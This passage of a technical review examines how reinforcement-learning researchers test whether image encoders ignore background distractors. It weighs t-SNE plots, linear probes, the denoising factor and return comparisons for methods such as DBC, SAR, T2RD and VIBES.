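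A less extreme encoder could get a perfect DF score while discarding information the task needs. Suppose its only feature is 1 when the walker is upright and 0 when it has fallen. Changing the background doesn't affect this feature, so Pos is zero, and DF is exactly 1 as long as both situations occur. But the encoder has discarded every joint angle. An average over random pairs doesn't show whether all different states have different features, so any test of invariance needs a second test that the encoder keeps the task-relevant state.

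Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, state exactly what an encoder may discard. An encoder can represent the optimal policy $\pi^*$ if

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(a \mid s_1) = \pi^*(a \mid s_2) \text{ for every action } a.$$

An encoder may merge two states only if the best behaviour in both is the same. In a four-state example, merging two states that needed different actions cut the best achievable return from 1.0 to 0.5. A stricter condition requires merged states to have the same optimal value for every action. The stricter condition matters because an agent may fail to learn the optimal policy even when its features can represent it.

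One experiment tested the idea in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. An encoder learned by working out which action had led from one frame to the next. The agent's actions affect neither the background nor the fruit, so an encoder trained this way can drop the fruit along with the background. A decoder recovered the fruit's position poorly from the frozen features, and an agent using them learned more slowly and reached a lower return than one using a better encoder. The difference between the two encoders grew when ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step, appeared behind the game. A state probe like this decoder can show that the fruit is missing from the features, which swapping the background can't do.

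Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare a state probe directly with two popular kinds of picture. In their task, a robot arm must fit a square nut onto a peg. For several encoders, they show a t-SNE map coloured by time within the episode and an attention map of the image regions that most influence an output. They also train a linear probe to predict the nut's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, relative to the gripper. They score the probe on held-out demonstrations with

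$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

| Encoder | t-SNE map | Yaw probe, $R^2$ | Task success after PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRP, their method | smooth path from early to late, shared across episodes | 0.81 | 93.8% |
| DINOv2, trained on general images | clusters unrelated to the stage of the task | 0.60 | 81.3% |
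| Time-contrastive | long strands that mostly separate episodes | 0.60 | 75.4% |
| Imitation learning | stages of the task mixed together | 0.50 | 86.7% |
| Untrained | not shown | 0.45 | 64.2% |

The imitation encoder's attention map highlights the nut, but the probe recovers the yaw from this encoder's features barely better than from those of an untrained network. An attention map can show which parts of an image an encoder attends to, but not what information it extracts from them. The t-SNE maps of DINOv2 and the time-contrastive encoder look quite different, even though their probe scores are the same.

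The final column gives success rates after further training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The encoder with the best probe score also has the highest success rate, but the imitation encoder does better than two encoders with higher probe scores. With three runs per encoder, the differences among these three could be due to chance. PPO also continues to train the encoders, so the final features differ from those the probe measured.

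Hung and colleagues also tested which inputs affect the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the return. They paired each state $i$ with a random state $j$, replaced only the image features of $i$ with those of $j$, and measured how far the estimate moved towards the one for $j$. A score of 0 means that the critic ignores the image, and 1 means that it follows the image completely. They repeated this with the robot's readings of its own position. A critic trained with SAC scored 0.09 for the image and 0.90 for the position readings, compared with 0.53 and 0.35 for VRP. The SAC critic would therefore barely use the nut's position even if a probe could read it perfectly from the encoder.

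$R^2$ is an average, so a high score can hide errors that matter. If a pole's angle has a standard deviation of 60 degrees, an $R^2$ of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of 6 degrees, which may be too large for balancing. Reporting the error separately for the states that need the most precision helps reveal such problems.

One can also test both requirements at once by changing the background between training and testing the state probe. For image classification, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trains a linear classifier on frozen features of ordinary photographs, then tests it on photographs with a different background pasted behind the object. The encoders it compares score similarly on ordinary photographs, but its own encoder is less sensitive to the new backgrounds. For the walker, one could train the joint-angle probe with some videos and test it with others. A large drop in $R^2$ would mean that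 the new videos disturb the features that encode the pose. $R^2$ can fall arbitrarily far below zero in such a test, so *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* reports any value below −1 as −1.

*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) uses a similar pairing to train robot policies. For each camera image, it creates one version with a new background and no distractors, and another in which something relevant to the task has changed. The training encourages invariance to the new background and sensitivity to the task change. The same pairs would make a good test, because an encoder that ignores everything would fail to respond to the task change.

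### Counting neighbours

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with DreamerV3-12M by measuring the share of nearest neighbours with the same background. This share can serve as a first check, and it requires background labels but no trained probe.

However, the count uses only the order of the distances. In the example where 40 photographs shift the features with a strength of 0.1, changing the photograph moves the features by 4.5 and changing the state moves them by 5. A frame's nearest neighbours are then the other frames with the same state, all of which have different photographs, so the background share is 0% even though the background moves the features almost as much as the state does. Reports of a low share should therefore include DF or the distances themselves.

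### Choosing a measure

For the walker, a single crossed set could supply all of these measurements. Pairing each of 500 states with each of 20 held-out videos would give 10,000 observations. The background probe could be trained on 400 of the states and tested on the other 100. The state probe could be trained on the same 400 states paired with 15 of the videos, and tested on the other 100 states paired with the other 5 videos.

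Using the same states for every agent makes their DFs easier to compare, but some agents may rarely visit those states. Luo and colleagues use each agent's own states because training does not push an agent to filter noise in situations it doesn't include. A good compromise is to draw states from all the agents' episodes and report the results separately for each agent's states.

| Measure | Claim it tests | What it needs | How it can mislead |
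|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising factor | Feature invariance, on average | The same states shown with several distractors | It depends on the states visited, hides rare failures, and can equal 1 when most of the state is lost |
| Background probe | Feature invariance | Frozen features, background labels and a split by episode or state | Failure may mean that the probe is too weak; success shows neither the size of the effect nor whether the policy uses it |
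| State probe | None of the three; it checks that the encoder keeps the state | True states from the simulator and an untrained encoder for comparison | A good average can hide errors in the states that matter most |
| Neighbour background share | Feature invariance, roughly | Background labels, several episodes per background and the chance level | It ignores the size of distances, so a strong effect can go unnoticed |
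| Action swap | Behavioural invariance | The policy head and the same states shown with several distractors | It covers only the states and distractors tested |
| Return with held-out distractors | Unchanged return | Full episodes with familiar and new distractors | An agent that never learned the task also passes, and a drop doesn't show which part of the network failed |

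## Have the methods with convincing plots proved robust?

The record is mixed. DBC and SAR both had plots in which similar poses lay together whatever the background, but scored poorly in later tests by other researchers. T2RD outperformed its rivals on the task shown in its plot but clearly lost on two others. VIBES has done well so far, though only its own developers have tested it. How much the low scores count against the plots depends on what caused them.

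### Has anyone tested plots against returns?

No published study appears to have rated the t-SNE plots of many agents and checked whether the ratings predict how well the agents perform with new distractors. The most closely related work measures the features directly rather than through plots.

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on how much return an agent can lose when a distractor appears. If the physics and the starting states don't change, the limit is

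$$\frac{L_r\, L_\pi\, \varrho\, (1-\gamma^{T+1})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\varrho$ is the largest distance between the features of a clean frame and those of its distracted version. $L_\pi$ is the largest factor by which the policy head can stretch a distance between features, $L_r$ is the most the reward can change per unit change in action, and $T+1$ is the number of steps. For the earlier two-feature agent whose action shifts with the background, $\varrho = 0.05$ and $L_\pi$ is about 10. With $L_r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a long episode, the limit is about 50, or half the largest possible discounted return.

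The proof compares rewards in the same states with and without the distractor, so it leaves out how a changed action leads to different later states. The true loss could therefore exceed the proof's upper limit. Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the loss can be small only if the feature distance is small. An upper limit doesn't imply this, because a policy head can produce the same action despite a large change in the features. They report that experiments on DMControl-GB agree with their theory, but the theory concerns distances in the full feature space, which a t-SNE plot doesn't show.

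*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a correlation between feature distance and returns. For each test video, it averaged the agent's features over ten trajectories and measured the distance from the average in the training environment. Returns were generally higher when this distance was smaller. But poor performance could also cause the larger distance. If a new video makes the walker fall over, the average changes because the agent sees more frames of a fallen walker, even if the encoder ignores the video.

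*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures six properties of features alongside performance on new tasks, but it doesn't rate plots either.

*The Importance of Being Adaptable* (Ntampaka, 2025), an astronomy paper, compares a map with later performance more directly. Ntampaka used t-SNE to check whether a network treated test data on galaxy clusters like its training data. The two sets overlapped on the map, yet the network was not accurate and well calibrated on the test set. Ntampaka concluded that such overlap is unlikely to be a sufficient proxy for accuracy on unfamiliar data. This is one case from another field, but the reasoning from the map is much the same as in the reinforcement-learning papers.

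### DBC in a large comparison

Luo and colleagues tested DBC and four other methods that learn a behavioural distance, along with two baselines, plain SAC and DeepMDP. They used 20 tasks in which the agent observes physical measurements and 14 in which it observes images. Pairing the tasks with different kinds and strengths of noise gave 370 combinations. Each agent trained for about two million steps, with 12 runs per combination for the measurement tasks and 5 for the image tasks.

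DBC consistently had the lowest returns of the seven methods, while SAC and DeepMDP did well. Two newer methods that learn distances did best, SimSR on most measurement tasks and RAP on most image tasks. The best method varied by task, and Luo and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from a few tasks.

The comparison with DeepMDP is especially awkward for DBC, which differs from it mainly in having a bisimulation loss. Adding this loss therefore seems to have done more harm than good. On three of the measurement tasks, with layer normalisation for both methods, the returns were:

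| Task | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 995 | 944 |
| Running (walker) | 776 | 343 |
| Turning an object with a finger, hard version | 926 | 96 |

DBC nearly solved the easiest task, so the implementation wasn't simply broken. It probably scored low on the other tasks because it learned them badly. New distractors can't explain those scores, because the training and test noise came from the same distribution. Implementation details also matter, since DBC's return on the running task was only 24 without layer normalisation.

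Luo and colleagues also raise doubts about the usual test bed, a grayscale video behind the robot. Some papers used grayscale backgrounds in their experiments but show coloured ones in their figures. SAC and DeepMDP did not find the grayscale video significantly harder than a plain background, and SAC's performance dropped little even when the videos were switched to unseen grayscale ones. A high return in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned any special invariance, since an agent with no loss designed for invariance can also achieve a high return.

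Other distractors were harder. Unseen colour videos lowered returns much more than unseen grayscale ones. All the methods struggled with unseen still images, probably because a fixed training image gives the encoder no variety to learn from. The hardest setting was random noise, redrawn for every background pixel in every frame. Luo and colleagues found this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that unpredictable noise should be easier to discard than a predictable video. At the least, a method's robustness to one kind of distractor is a poor predictor of its robustness to another.

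So the DBC case shows that an agent with an attractive plot can still perform poorly. It is much weaker evidence about whether a plot on one task predicts robustness on another, because DBC did badly even with familiar noise. A low return also doesn't refute the plot as evidence about the features, because the agent could fail to learn to run even if its encoder ignored the background perfectly. Luo and colleagues didn't draw t-SNE plots of their own DBC encoders, and these plots might have looked quite different from the 2020 one. They also note that earlier evaluations had reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

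### DBC and SAR with three distractors at once

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with rival methods on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. They used the suite's "easy" level but switched on all three distractors: a background video, a changing body colour and a moving camera. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with four videos and were tested with four others. Some of the scores come from earlier papers.

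| Method | Mean return | Who ran it | Similar poses on different backgrounds, in an earlier plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | Freed and colleagues | close together |
| HRSSM | 599 | Freed and colleagues | – |
| CoRe | 586 | earlier work | – |
| CURL | 391 | earlier work | far apart |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 | Freed and colleagues | – |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | 265 | earlier work | far apart |
| SAR | 173 | Freed and colleagues | close together |
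| DBC | 68 | Freed and colleagues | close together |

CURL was the baseline that looked untidy in Fan and Li's plot, and DrQ was the one that looked untidy in SAR's, yet both finished above SAR and DBC here. From the plots alone, we would have guessed the opposite order. The comparison is rough, though, because the plots come from different papers and the DrQ entry uses a different learning algorithm (QT-Opt) from the agent in the SAR plot.

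The setting is also harder than the one behind the SAR plot. Liang and colleagues changed only the background. Four tasks appear in both papers, and both have scores for CURL, which makes it a useful control:

| Task | SAR, background only | SAR, all three | CURL, background only | CURL, all three | DBC, background only | DBC, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 768 | 286 | 659 | 102 | 193 | 99 |
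| Swinging up a pole | 651 | 351 | 509 | 432 | 214 | 119 |
| Running (cheetah) | 446 | 240 | 348 | 233 | 43 | 62 |
| Reaching a target | 795 | 108 | 589 | 253 | 210 | 89 |
| Average | 665 | 246 | 526 | 255 | 165 | 92 |

SAR's average score in the harder setting is 37% of its earlier one, and CURL's is 48%. Freed and colleagues didn't run CURL themselves, so their code can't have caused its lower scores. The extra distractors therefore probably explain much of SAR's drop as well. The scoring may also contribute, since Liang and colleagues describe their figures as "best episode scores", while Freed and colleagues report mean returns at the end of training. But SAR was 139 points ahead of CURL with new backgrounds alone and about level with it once the colours and camera changed too.

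A moving camera may hurt SAR because the method trains its encoder to keep whatever moves in step with the agent's actions. When the camera also moves, the robot's position in the image follows those actions less closely. Nobody has tested this explanation by running SAR with one distractor switched on at a time.

Freed and colleagues explain the many low scores on the target-reaching task differently. They suspect that many encoders represent the target poorly because its position changes between episodes and doesn't respond to the agent's actions. This can't fully explain SAR's low score, since SAR scored 795 on the same task when only the background changed.

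Weak learning is harder to rule out. On the two tasks that Liang and colleagues didn't use, SAR scored 14 for spinning an object and 36 for walking, out of a possible 1,000. These scores suggest that the agent never learned the tasks under these conditions. Freed and colleagues don't report returns with the training videos, so readers can't tell how much an agent's return fell when the videos were new.

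Differences in implementation may also have played a part. Freed and colleagues wrote the code for competing methods with AI assistants and checked it themselves, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's. These agents were already difficult to reproduce. Liang and colleagues dropped DBC from their driving experiment because its public code didn't reach its published performance. But their own runs of DBC also scored poorly, as did those of Luo and colleagues. Since three groups reported low returns for DBC, a mistake by one of them is unlikely to explain its results, but SAR has been rerun only once.

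I therefore count SAR as moderate evidence that a plot made with one kind of distractor doesn't predict robustness to a harder mixture. It is weak evidence about different tasks, because the distractors, scoring and code also changed. Neither the caption nor the discussion of the SAR plot identifies the task shown.

VIBES is the encouraging case because its plot and its return agree on the target-reaching task, which the map came from. With unseen videos, it scored 930 on that task, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 598. But on walking, VIBES scored 574, significantly below CoRe's 744 and the 678 of CURL, whose map in Fan and Li's paper was untidy.

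### T2RD on five tasks

The returns in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* allow a much cleaner comparison, because they cover several tasks under the same test conditions. T2RD's ten-state t-SNE map came from the pole swing-up task. These are the returns of the four methods on that map with the hardest video backgrounds in DMControl-GB:

| Task | T2RD | SGQN | PIE-G | SVEA |
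|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole (plotted) | 725 | 544 | 401 | 393 |
| Spinning an object | 833 | 822 | 762 | 335 |
| Standing | 895 | 851 | 852 | 834 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 616 | 782 | 786 | 403 |
| Walking | 444 | 739 | 600 | 385 |
| Average | 703 | 748 | 680 | 470 |

On the plotted task, T2RD has both the tidiest t-SNE plot and the highest return. This is some evidence that the plot is informative, but with four methods the two would match by chance one time in four. T2RD is 295 points behind SGQN on the walking task and 170 behind PIE-G on the ball-catching task, and SGQN has the higher average across all five tasks. The plot's ranking of T2RD above SVEA is better supported, since T2RD beats SVEA on every task.

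Most of the explanations for the DBC and SAR results don't work here. T2RD had clearly learned to walk, because it scored 849 with new colours and 821 with easier videos, and it scored 965 and 893 on catching the ball in the same two settings. The low scores therefore come from the hard backgrounds. The method and the test setting are the same across the five tasks, so a different distractor or a careless reimplementation by a rival group can't explain why T2RD leads on one task and trails on another. The gap on walking is also far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is 27 for T2RD and 21 for SGQN.

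This makes T2RD the strongest evidence that a plot on one task doesn't predict robustness on another. But it doesn't show that the plot was wrong about the pole task, because each task has its own training runs, and the walking encoder is a different network from the one plotted. A plot of the walking encoder might have looked much worse, but the paper doesn't include one.

T2RD's lead on the plotted task also depends heavily on its training images. When T2RD trained only with blended photographs, its return on the pole task fell from 725 to 519, slightly below SGQN's 544. When SGQN trained with T2RD's combination of altered images, its return rose to 596. So some of the lead comes from the images rather than from how T2RD separates relevant features from irrelevant ones.

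The t-SNE plots for T2RD and VIBES each show the task on which the method had its largest lead over its rivals. That task may have been chosen for other reasons, but a reader who takes the plot as typical will expect too much of the method on the remaining tasks.

### Did the plots ever measure robustness?

A simpler explanation applies to every case. A plot of features leaves out the policy head, the agent's skill at the task and any distractor that wasn't in the plotted frames. Bergam and colleagues prove that it can't reliably show even how strongly the features' clusters are separated. We should therefore expect some agents with low returns to produce tidy plots. The opposite also happens. On the robot-arm tasks, DreamerV3's features grouped by background, but its return was high.

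The plots can still have some predictive value under this explanation. An encoder that mixes up poses whenever the background changes should, on average, make it harder for the policy head to select good actions, and a good plot might reveal that mixing. The existing evidence is too limited to show how often this happens. It consists of a handful of plots, mostly one per method, which the methods' own developers chose.

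The missing study wouldn't be especially difficult. The T2RD comparison alone involves four methods, five tasks and five runs of each, or 100 trained agents. Researchers could draw a plot for every agent, using the same states paired with the same backgrounds, and ask people who don't know the returns to rate the plots. Within each task, they could then compare the ratings with the share of return that each agent loses when the background changes. They would have to leave out agents that never learned the task, since those have almost no return to lose. It would also be useful to compute the denoising factor for the same agents. It is easier to interpret than a plot, so a plot is only worth drawing for this purpose if it predicts the loss at least as well.
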